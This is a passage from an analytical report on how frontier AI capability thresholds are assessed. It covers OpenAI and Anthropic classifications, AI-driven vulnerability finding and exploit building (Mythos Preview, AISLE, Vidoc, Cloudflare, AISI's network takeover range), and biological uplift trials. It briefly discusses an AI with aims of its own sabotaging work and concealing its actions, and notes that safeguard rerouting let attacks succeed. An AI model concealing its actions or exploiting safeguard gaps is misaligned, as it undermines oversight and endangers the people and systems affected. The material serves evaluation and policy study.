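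It is unclear whether the classification applied to the model or to the whole system. OpenAI applied it to "this launch", but the threshold is about what a model could do. ChatGPT agent combined a new model from the same family as o3 with a new set of tools, so comparing it with o3 does not separate the model's effect from that of the tools. To do that, OpenAI would have had to test o3 with all of the agent's tools and the new model without them. SecureBio found that the improvement appeared mainly in tasks involving many sources, which suggests that the search tools, or the new model's skill in using them, made much of the difference. A few weeks later, OpenAI gave the same classification to a model, gpt-5-thinking, in nearly the same words and with the same admission about the evidence.

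The precautions that followed covered both the model and the system. OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons, and it responded safely to 87.9% of a set of difficult prompts written by biologists. For the rest, OpenAI relied on the system. A fast classifier picked out anything related to biology, and a second model judged whether the response was safe to show. Both monitors covered the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers, and OpenAI could ban accounts that kept asking for dangerous material. OpenAI also had to strengthen its security against theft, because a stolen copy of the weights would keep the refusal training but run without the monitoring.

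### What the thresholds apply to now

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that the company's model Astra had met the threshold for Critical, its highest category, in cybersecurity. This meant that Astra, given "the right tools and access", could find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. The classification assigns the capability to the model but describes what the model can do inside a suitable system. That is a sensible way to regulate weights that many people might equip with tools, but it makes the classification depend on which tools OpenAI considered when deciding what the right ones were.

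The same model name can refer to different weights. In August 2026 OpenAI put more capable versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while its coding product Codex kept running the July versions under the same names. OpenAI published a separate system card for the August release and treated it as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

The policy behind these decisions has also been changing. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. This check would come before there is a finished product to test, so it would have to cover the model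 in training and its training environment.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for what people could do with a model. A model reaches the first chemical and biological threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Testers generally worked with an earlier helpful-only version that had web search and research tools, so the judgement about the model relies on tests of a system.

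Another of Anthropic's categories, the danger that an AI with aims of its own might sabotage important work, explicitly depends on how people use the AI. Anthropic asks whether people rely heavily on the AI and have given it extensive access to sensitive assets, and whether it can act independently and conceal what it does. The same weights could therefore meet these conditions when a company uses them to run its servers, but not when they are used in a homework app.

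Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work there, say its framework, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, focuses on assessing and reducing risk before a model is deployed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's testers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro tools and scaffolds, so the company too draws conclusions about a model from how a system performs.

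It is harder to establish whether a new tool leads to a new assessment. ChatGPT agent got its own assessment, but it had new weights as well as new tools, so the case does not show whether OpenAI would have assessed the tools alone. Anthropic says it publishes assessments in a system card with each new model and in periodic risk reports on all its models together. A scaffold that an outside firm releases between those publications has no scheduled assessment of its own, although the next report can take it into account. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers watch public leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new techniques and retest models already in use when one appears. They present this as a possible future for evaluations, which suggests that it is not yet normal practice.

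### One model released as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's two current releases show how a company can apply one capability judgement to two systems. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), the two releases share one underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, but differ in safeguards and access. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes the public version.

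| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The general public, through paid plans and cloud services | Organisations that Anthropic approves for cybersecurity or biomedical work |
| Flagged cybersecurity request | In most Claude applications, Opus 4.8 answers instead | More permissive safeguards for approved users |
| Flagged biology request | In most Claude applications, Opus 5 answers instead | More permissive safeguards for approved users |
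| Score on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks | 74.6% | 75.3% |

The scores are nearly equal on work that the safeguards mostly don't affect. For dangerous skills, Anthropic's product page gives only the Mythos figures, including 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, and puts them, with a label, in the Fable 5.2 column. That placement makes sense for a reader who wants to know what the weights can do, but a Fable customer who sends the same tasks may get answers from Opus 4.8. A business that builds on Fable through Anthropic's API has to set up this rerouting itself, so the name "Fable 5.2" covers more than one system.

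The previous pair differed more on one test. In a software blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The two had identical weights, but the cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. paddo also found that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests happened while the fallback model was running. So a safeguard that blocks access to a dangerous ability can also switch users to a model that is easier to attack.

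For the 5.1 pair, Anthropic explained that it tests Mythos to measure the underlying capabilities and Fable to learn what ordinary users will experience. It ran its assessments against the catastrophic-risk thresholds on Mythos and the helpful-only version. That is the right choice for deciding how well to protect the weights, since a thief would not be bound by Fable's filters. But the safety of the public release depends just as much on the strength of those filters, which a capability score doesn't measure. Anthropic also adds safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. It restricted access to Mythos 5.1's help with some advanced biology research after concluding that the model fell short of CB-2.

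Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its account of an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. The teams had significant practical problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and the use of tools, and not necessarily to the model's ability. If so, the same weights might have done better in a better product, and this exercise too gives a lower bound on the model's capability. Anthropic also found persistent failures of scientific judgement, which a better interface would be less likely to fix. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably has not reached CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have shown that it had.

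## Vulnerability finding in 2026: a restricted model and cheap models in purpose-built systems

In spring 2026 several companies tried different combinations of model and system on the same security flaws. Their results show that a good system can make up for a weaker model much better in some parts of hacking than in others.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or input that uses it. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a model with tools, found a vulnerability in the database program SQLite in 2024, but that single success could not show how much the model and the tools each contributed.

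### What Anthropic reported

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic gave access only to Project Glasswing, a group of companies and open-source developers who would use it to repair important software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model.

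Their scaffold was simple. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, started Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and asked it in one paragraph to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most promising on a scale of 1 to 5. A final copy reviewed each report and discarded trivial ones. AddressSanitizer, a standard tool, showed whether reported errors in how a program uses memory were real.

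The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of a server, with no human help after the initial request. An outside company had exploited the same flaw with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but that model needed human guidance.

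The best evidence about the model itself comes from an experiment on Firefox. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so these were not complete attacks on the browser. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this work, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the improvement to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

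After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the model had produced no working exploit that an attacker could use remotely, though it wrote several for someone who already had an account on the machine. Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic withheld the details.

### AISLE's test of the same flaws

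Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security start-up AISLE, soon replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, arguing that Anthropic had presented several different jobs as a single ability. AISLE sells a system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities using models from various developers, so it had a commercial interest in showing that customers did not need Mythos.

| Stage | The job | What AISLE's first tests covered |
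|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Picking out the parts of a large codebase that are worth examining | Nothing, because AISLE chose the code |
| Detection | Seeing what is wrong with a given piece of code | One call to each model, without tools |
| Triage | Telling real flaws from false alarms and judging their severity | A short exercise, and later a check on repaired code |
| Patching | Repairing the flaw without breaking anything else | No working patches |
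| Exploitation | Turning the flaw into a working attack | Discussion only, with no code run |

AISLE gave eight small or cheap models only the vulnerable function from the FreeBSD code, told them where its data came from and asked them to assess it. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The flaw is easy to see in isolation because the function copies data from the network without checking that it fits.

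The OpenBSD flaw is subtler and depends on how computers handle numbers that grow too large. AISLE's prompt hinted at this, but only one of the eight models, OpenAI's freely downloadable GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the full reasoning. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

A reader then pointed out that a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20b, still reported a vulnerability when given the repaired FreeBSD function. AISLE ran six of the models three times each on the old and repaired versions. All six found the flaw in the old code every time. On the repaired code, only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three runs, and three models were wrong in all three.

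This makes the eight-out-of-eight result less informative, since a model that called every function vulnerable would have got the same score. False alarms also matter more in a large program, where most code is sound. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions contain a flaw, and a model catches all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will produce about 510 reports, of which only about 2% identify real flaws.

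Fort concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", meaning that the system is the advantage competitors can't easily copy. On this view, the false alarms support the argument because the rest of the system has to catch them. Fort also argued that a good scaffold would isolate suspicious code anyway, as Anthropic's did by ranking files. But AISLE had started from a flaw that Mythos had already found. A scaffold searching for unknown flaws has to isolate thousands of pieces of code, without a hint about what is wrong with any of them. Fort acknowledged that the tests did not cover discovery from start to finish and gave an upper bound on how well the same models would do in an autonomous scan.

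### Finding the flaw in a whole codebase

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, measured how much difference isolating the vulnerable function made. It ran each of five models eight times with the whole file, then eight times with only that function. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs with the whole file, but identified at least two of the flaw's three parts in every run with the function alone. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 made the right function its main finding in two of eight runs with the whole file and in all eight with the function alone. No model fully explained either flaw from the whole file.

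Vidoc Security, another company selling an AI security product, got better results from some of the same models. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes the company's workflow, which was built on an open-source coding agent. The model divided a file into chunks, and then a separate agent examined each chunk and could consult the rest of the codebase.

| Software with the flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
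|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 0 of 3 runs |
| Botan, a cryptography library | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| FFmpeg, a video library | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL, a cryptography library | Partial | Partial |

Opus 4.6 never found the OpenBSD flaw with Semgrep's plain prompt but always found it in Vidoc's workflow. The two companies graded answers differently and ran few trials, but this is good evidence that dividing up the work can reveal an ability that a plain prompt does not. The model mattered too, since GPT-5.4 never found the flaw in the same workflow.

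Vidoc still chose which file to examine. It says examining a file costs under $30, but the FreeBSD kernel has roughly 35,000 files, so examining them all could cost up to about $1 million. Someone therefore has to know which files to try first or find a much cheaper way to examine them all.

AISLE tried the cheaper approach with a small program called nano-analyzer. Fort explains in *System Over Model* that a cheap model writes a security briefing on each file, uses the briefing to search the file for flaws, and then rechecks each suspected flaw over several rounds. Given the whole vulnerable FreeBSD file, GPT-OSS-120b and GPT-5.4 each found the flaw in all three runs, three other models each found it in two, and Qwen3 32B found it in one.

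AISLE then ran the scanner over the entire FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model. The scan took ten hours and left hundreds of findings after filtering. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings with help from coding assistants, and some were real, unfixed bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them. This scan, another of OpenBSD and all the benchmark runs cost less than $100 in total.

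This largely answers the objection that AISLE had tested only isolated code. A cheap model run over all the code can find real flaws without being pointed to them. But AISLE does not name the models behind the coding assistants, so a stronger model may have supplied some of the judgement. The scanner also reliably detected only a handful of the OpenSSL flaws AISLE had found earlier, and Fort does not report that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw from Anthropic's announcement.

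AISLE's full product later did well on curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. On 24 August 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in the program and that OpenAI's Codex Security also listed no findings. AISLE then submitted 29 reports. Within days, curl's security team had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026).

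The curl result is stronger evidence than AISLE's own benchmarks because outsiders judged the findings and Stenberg had published the Mythos result beforehand. But it compares two complete products, and Fort does not state which models AISLE used or what the search cost, so the result cannot show how much of AISLE's success came from its system.

Spending also makes the claims for Mythos harder to assess. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the number of serious vulnerabilities 21 large organisations recorded in May 2026 was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the review leaves open how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities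 if someone had paid for as much searching.

### Checking and repairing what the model finds

AISLE's scanner is the most direct example of a system making up for a model's poor judgement. When GPT-OSS-20b checked the repaired FreeBSD function in a single call, it wrongly flagged it all three times. Inside the scanner, which repeats its checks, the same model did not report the repaired flaw in any of three runs on the repaired file. But the test counted only reports of this one known flaw, so a scanner can pass it while reporting many other flaws that don't exist.

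clearbluejar, a security researcher who teaches courses on such systems, counted those other reports. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes running AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two downloadable models, GPT-OSS-20b and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Both runs left the known flaw off the final list. But when clearbluejar repeated the scan of the vulnerable file with Gemma, it found the flaw 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived 11 of 14 repeat checks. The first misses were largely bad luck, which is also a reason to be careful with AISLE's and Vidoc's results from three runs.

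The false alarms were a more lasting problem. Of the 30 findings on Gemma's final list, only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the known flaw. clearbluejar then added a stage that asked the same model whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. This cut the list from 30 to five but didn't remove every false alarm. When clearbluejar fed in the known flaw separately, the stage kept it in all five tries.

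Strong models benefit from this kind of structure too. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare estimates in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that a single session with an ordinary coding agent would usefully cover perhaps a tenth of a percent of a hundred-thousand-line repository. It built a system that ran about fifty agents at once on narrow questions and had another agent try to disprove each finding. Using a second agent to challenge findings removed far more noise than telling one agent to be careful.

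Mythos Preview still produced clearer reports and fewer doubtful findings than earlier models, partly because it could write and run code to trigger a suspected flaw, then revise its guess if nothing happened. Its judgement was less reliable without such a test. Ziegler, of the security-testing company XBOW, found that the model sometimes rejected real flaws on technicalities and tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), companies consistently got the best results by pairing such models with experienced researchers.

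The model also seems better at recognising flaws than at rating their severity, according to Anthropic's own figures. Experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the first 198 reports they reviewed. Anthropic later reported that reviewers, mostly from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% of these to be real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

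VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, doubted even Anthropic's claim about how many of the reported flaws were real. Five months into the project, it counted 202 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, fewer than the number of withdrawn or duplicate findings. This means software maintainers got fewer new and useful reports than Anthropic's figure suggests, but it doesn't disprove the figure, because a duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else reported first.

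Nobody in this episode tested patching as carefully as detection. Cloudflare let a model write its own patches and saw a few that fixed the original bug but broke something else the code depended on. The usual remedy is to rerun the software's existing tests, which works whichever model wrote the patch. Cloudflare warns security teams against skipping those tests to release patches faster.

### Building working attacks

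The model made the clearest difference in exploitation. When Cloudflare ran other leading models in the same system, those models found a fair number of the same bugs but stopped before combining them into a working attack. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit. The comparison slightly favours Mythos, because Cloudflare had adapted its system to the model's strengths, but the Firefox experiment supports the same conclusion.

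AISLE's evidence does not contradict this. Its models could discuss how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none found Mythos's solution to one practical obstacle, and AISLE did not test the alternatives they suggested. Fort thought tools would probably narrow the gap. In a later article, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claimed to match Mythos at finding flaws but explicitly made no such claim about writing exploits. Vidoc did not attempt an exploit either.

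*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. This weakens AISLE's case against the restriction. Finding flaws with cheap models helps defenders, who can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it, but attackers would still have to develop the exploits and combine them.

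The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

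The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI gave the model access to it at the start. The result therefore applies to small, poorly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. The amount of computing also mattered, because performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same network in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved network in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the original result by finishing the first network in three of ten attempts.

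Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend (plausible range: three to thirteen months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

XBOW's tests show that the system still matters at this stage. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that replacing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview in XBOW's agents reduced the number of website vulnerabilities they missed by 42%. The agents had to prove each flaw with a working demonstration. Even with the strongest model, removing access to the live website, which let the agents see how the site responded, hurt performance more than removing the source code, although every flaw in the test was visible in the code.

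XBOW also found that on these tests a cheaper model given more time could be more accurate for less money. More computing can therefore make up for a weaker model in some kinds of exploitation, but it would have been a poor substitute in the Firefox experiment. Assuming the two models made similar numbers of attempts there, Opus 4.6 would have needed about 90 times as many to match Mythos Preview's exploit count, while XBOW expected Mythos Preview to cost only five times as much per token.

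## Measuring uplift against internet access

To assess whether an AI could help people make biological weapons, researchers measure how much it improves people's performance on safer substitute tasks, such as writing a plan or growing harmless cells. They call this improvement uplift. They use substitutes because they cannot test a biological weapon the way they test a hacking agent's attack, by trying it on a test machine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, describes an uplift study as one in which people attempt difficult tasks with and without AI assistance.

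Marginal uplift is the outcome with the AI minus the outcome with the baseline, which is whatever people could have used instead. If 30% of people complete a task with a model and the internet, and 20% complete it with the internet alone, the marginal uplift is 10 percentage points.

Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised controlled trial. They recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to a group with the model or a control group with only the internet. Random assignment evens out differences in skill and motivation if the groups are large enough, so a difference in results is probably due to the model. In good trials, the graders also don't know which group produced which work.

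### Absolute and relative uplift

Researchers can also report uplift as a ratio, but the ratio and the difference can lead to opposite conclusions about who gains more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous project from 0.1% to 0.5%, and a trained biologist's from 20% to 30%. The novice's chance rises by a larger factor (5 versus 1.5), but the biologist's rises by more percentage points (10 versus 0.4). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise states that well-resourced groups may get less relative uplift from AI but a larger absolute effect.

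The number of people who might try also matters. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* supposed that one person in a million would kill millions if they could. That would be 300 of 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of the 200,000 with biology doctorates. With the invented rates above, the model would add 1.2 expected successes among the novices (300 × 0.004) and 0.02 among the biologists (0.2 × 0.1). The post's author accepted the point about numbers but replied that uplift for experts comes earlier. By the time a model can get a complete beginner through a project, it has already helped people with partial training past the steps where they were stuck.

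### The marginal-risk framework and the first trials

Comparing models with existing technology became standard in the policy debate through an argument about open models, whose weights anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed judging these models by their marginal risk. An analyst first specifies the threat, then assesses the risk and defences that already exist without open models. The analyst then gathers evidence of what the models add, asks how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining assumptions. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the available research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

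The framework leaves open which baseline to use. A related policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises, suggests comparing open models with either closed models or older technologies, and these comparisons can give very different answers. The framework also leaves open how much marginal risk is too much. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that it sets out steps but no exact criteria.

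The research institute RAND ran one of the first trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) reports that RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would often produce a gap at least that large). With 15 teams, the trial could have detected only a large effect, and it tested models from summer 2023.

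OpenAI's study, published in January 2024, included 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant either. Both studies are now of historical interest because they did not test the later models that outscored experts on virology tests.

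### Trials with newer models

Anthropic's 2025 trial gave a clearer result. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. According to Gupta and colleagues, the Opus 4 group scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and the group with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

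Both ratios compare the marks that graders gave the plans against a detailed rubric, so they don't measure the chance of success. A plan with two and a half times the marks can still fail because of one mistake. Anthropic acknowledged that text-based trials leave out access to materials, persistence and tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to put into words). It still gave Opus 4 stricter safeguards, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed this trial but none at six other developers.

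The best evidence on practical skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation Active Site. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had access to a real laboratory for eight weeks and worked alone on five tasks that represented stages of making a virus. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 had access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 had access to the internet alone.

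Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). So few people finished that the result is compatible with anything from the models cutting success to about a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

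The intermediate results favour the models slightly. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without. The group with the models succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these people and models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

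Language models helped novices much more with computer-based biology tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, some for up to 13 hours. Forty-seven, who had scientific backgrounds and did coding tasks, were each randomly assigned to a single condition. The other ten alternated between working with and without models, so the study was only partly randomised. Accuracy rose from about 5% without the models to just over 17% with them.

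Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For the same answers, the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4, and the absolute uplift is about 12 percentage points.

Novices showed no uplift on one set of problems, a long virology task on which they scored 0.534 with the models and 0.582 without. Everyone doing the task had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage, which would have been in finding the paper. Missing instructions and some model refusals also affected the task. If their explanation is right, the same model's measured uplift will differ considerably depending on whether the baseline is internet access alone or internet access plus the right paper.

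The models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 0.492 alone, while novices using them scored 0.253. The result of an uplift trial therefore depends on the user and the interface as well as the model, and novices who learned to ask better questions might gain more from the same model.

In July 2026 Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, published a much larger planning trial. They recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and compared an unreleased model with an ordinary search engine. Some participants used the model from the start, while others first planned without it and then used it to revise their work. Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the scoring scale in both comparisons. Only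 the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer met the criteria when retested.

The biological plans showed no material uplift, although experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of cases. The threshold of a tenth of the scale measures absolute uplift, so it is hard to reach where success is rare. The lowest of the experts' average ratings gave the model-assisted biological plans a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, so even a rise from zero would have fallen short of ten points on that rating. Other measures, such as the accuracy of each stage, left more room for improvement, so the negative result is still some evidence against material uplift. It does not contradict Anthropic's result, because the model, participants and scoring were all different. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*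 advises against directly comparing estimates from such different designs.

Anthropic's more recent trials are smaller and use weaker baselines. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had seven chemists with doctorates work with the model and three with only the internet. It reports significant uplift, but one unusual participant in a control group of three could shift the group's average a good deal. Five three-person teams also planned biological scenarios with the model. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, though all of their plans proved to have critical gaps. Anthropic describes no control group for these teams.

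Anthropic also ran its 16-hour crop-protection exercise with Mythos 5, and expert graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. No team tried the task without the model, so the comparison relies on the graders' estimate. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to rate uplift from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few specialists could give). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, accepts Anthropic's overall conclusion but objects to relying on so few experts without independent checks.

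### The missing group with tools and no model

Most of these trials compare a person who has a model with a person who has internet access. The trials differ in what else came with the model.

| Trial | What the people with AI had | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Internet and a language model | Internet |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Internet and GPT-4 | Internet |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Internet and Claude without safeguards | Internet |
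| Hong and colleagues | Internet and models from three companies | Internet with AI blocked |
| Zhang and colleagues | Internet, several models and Google's Deep Research agent | Internet with AI summaries off |
| Gupta and colleagues | An unreleased model | An ordinary search engine |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 biology teams | The model, web search and research tools | No control group |

None of these trials included a group that had specialist biological software but no language model. This matters little when the model is an ordinary chatbot, but when the model can run other programs, the uplift attributed to it in a trial without such a group includes whatever those programs contribute.

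Biological design tools are programs that predict how a protein, a stretch of DNA or another molecule will behave, or propose new molecules. Many are themselves AI models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. RFdiffusion, for instance, designs new proteins. When a language model runs such a program, it chooses the inputs and interprets the results, but the program produces the design. In the terms used for the calculator, this is largely supplied capability, and a specialist could get it without a language model.

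Researchers have begun to test models together with their tools. The benchmark *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) measures how well language models use protein design tools, and *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) tests agents that design mutations. On a third benchmark, *ABC-Bench* (2026), agents outperformed the median human expert at tasks that included designing DNA fragments. A laboratory robot then followed instructions the models had written and produced DNA with the expected sequence, according to *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening such designs.

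The robot supplied the manual skill that the novices in Active Site's laboratory had struggled to learn. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the effect of models with added scaffolds or laboratory automation. A person who could hand the physical work to an automated laboratory might get an uplift closer to the one Zhang and colleagues measured in computer-based tasks. But *BioFirewall* notes that most links between design software and automated laboratories are still mock-ups or dry runs.

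A tools-only group would show how much of such a result depends on the language model. Suppose a trial had the following success rates, which are invented for illustration.

| | Internet only | Internet and design software | Internet, design software and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2% | 3% | 20% |
| Specialists | 20% | 50% | 55% |

Without the middle column, the researchers would report an uplift of 18 points for novices and 35 for specialists, and would probably conclude that the model was most dangerous in expert hands. The middle column shows the opposite, because the model adds 17 points for novices, who could do almost nothing with the software alone, and only 5 for specialists, who got the other 30 from the software. Restricting the model would therefore prevent most of the novices' gain, but limiting the specialists would require restricting the design software too. Testing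 another group with the model but no software would show whether the novices needed both, as in the earlier example of interacting parts.

People in an internet-only group could find free design software, but few novices would, so this group is a poor substitute for one that receives the software already installed, with instructions. The novices' middle figure might be higher than in the invented table if the software has a good interface.

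Anthropic has run one test that comes close to a tools-only baseline. With the company Dyno Therapeutics, it compared how well Mythos 5 and protein language models, which learn from protein sequences, predict the properties of altered virus shells. The test can show whether a general model predicts better than specialist ones, but it involves no people, so it cannot show what a person could do with the specialist software alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish separate scores for people alone, AI alone and people with AI, and that researchers study how tools and scaffolds affect uplift. For agents, developers would need to publish two scores for people alone, one with the specialist tools and one without.

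Better tools will not necessarily help a novice. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) presents an agent for designing proteins and warns that people could ask the agent for harmful molecules. It also warns that the agent could confidently present wrong designs to non-experts. A trial that counts finished designs would miss these errors unless someone checked whether the designs worked.

### A baseline that moves

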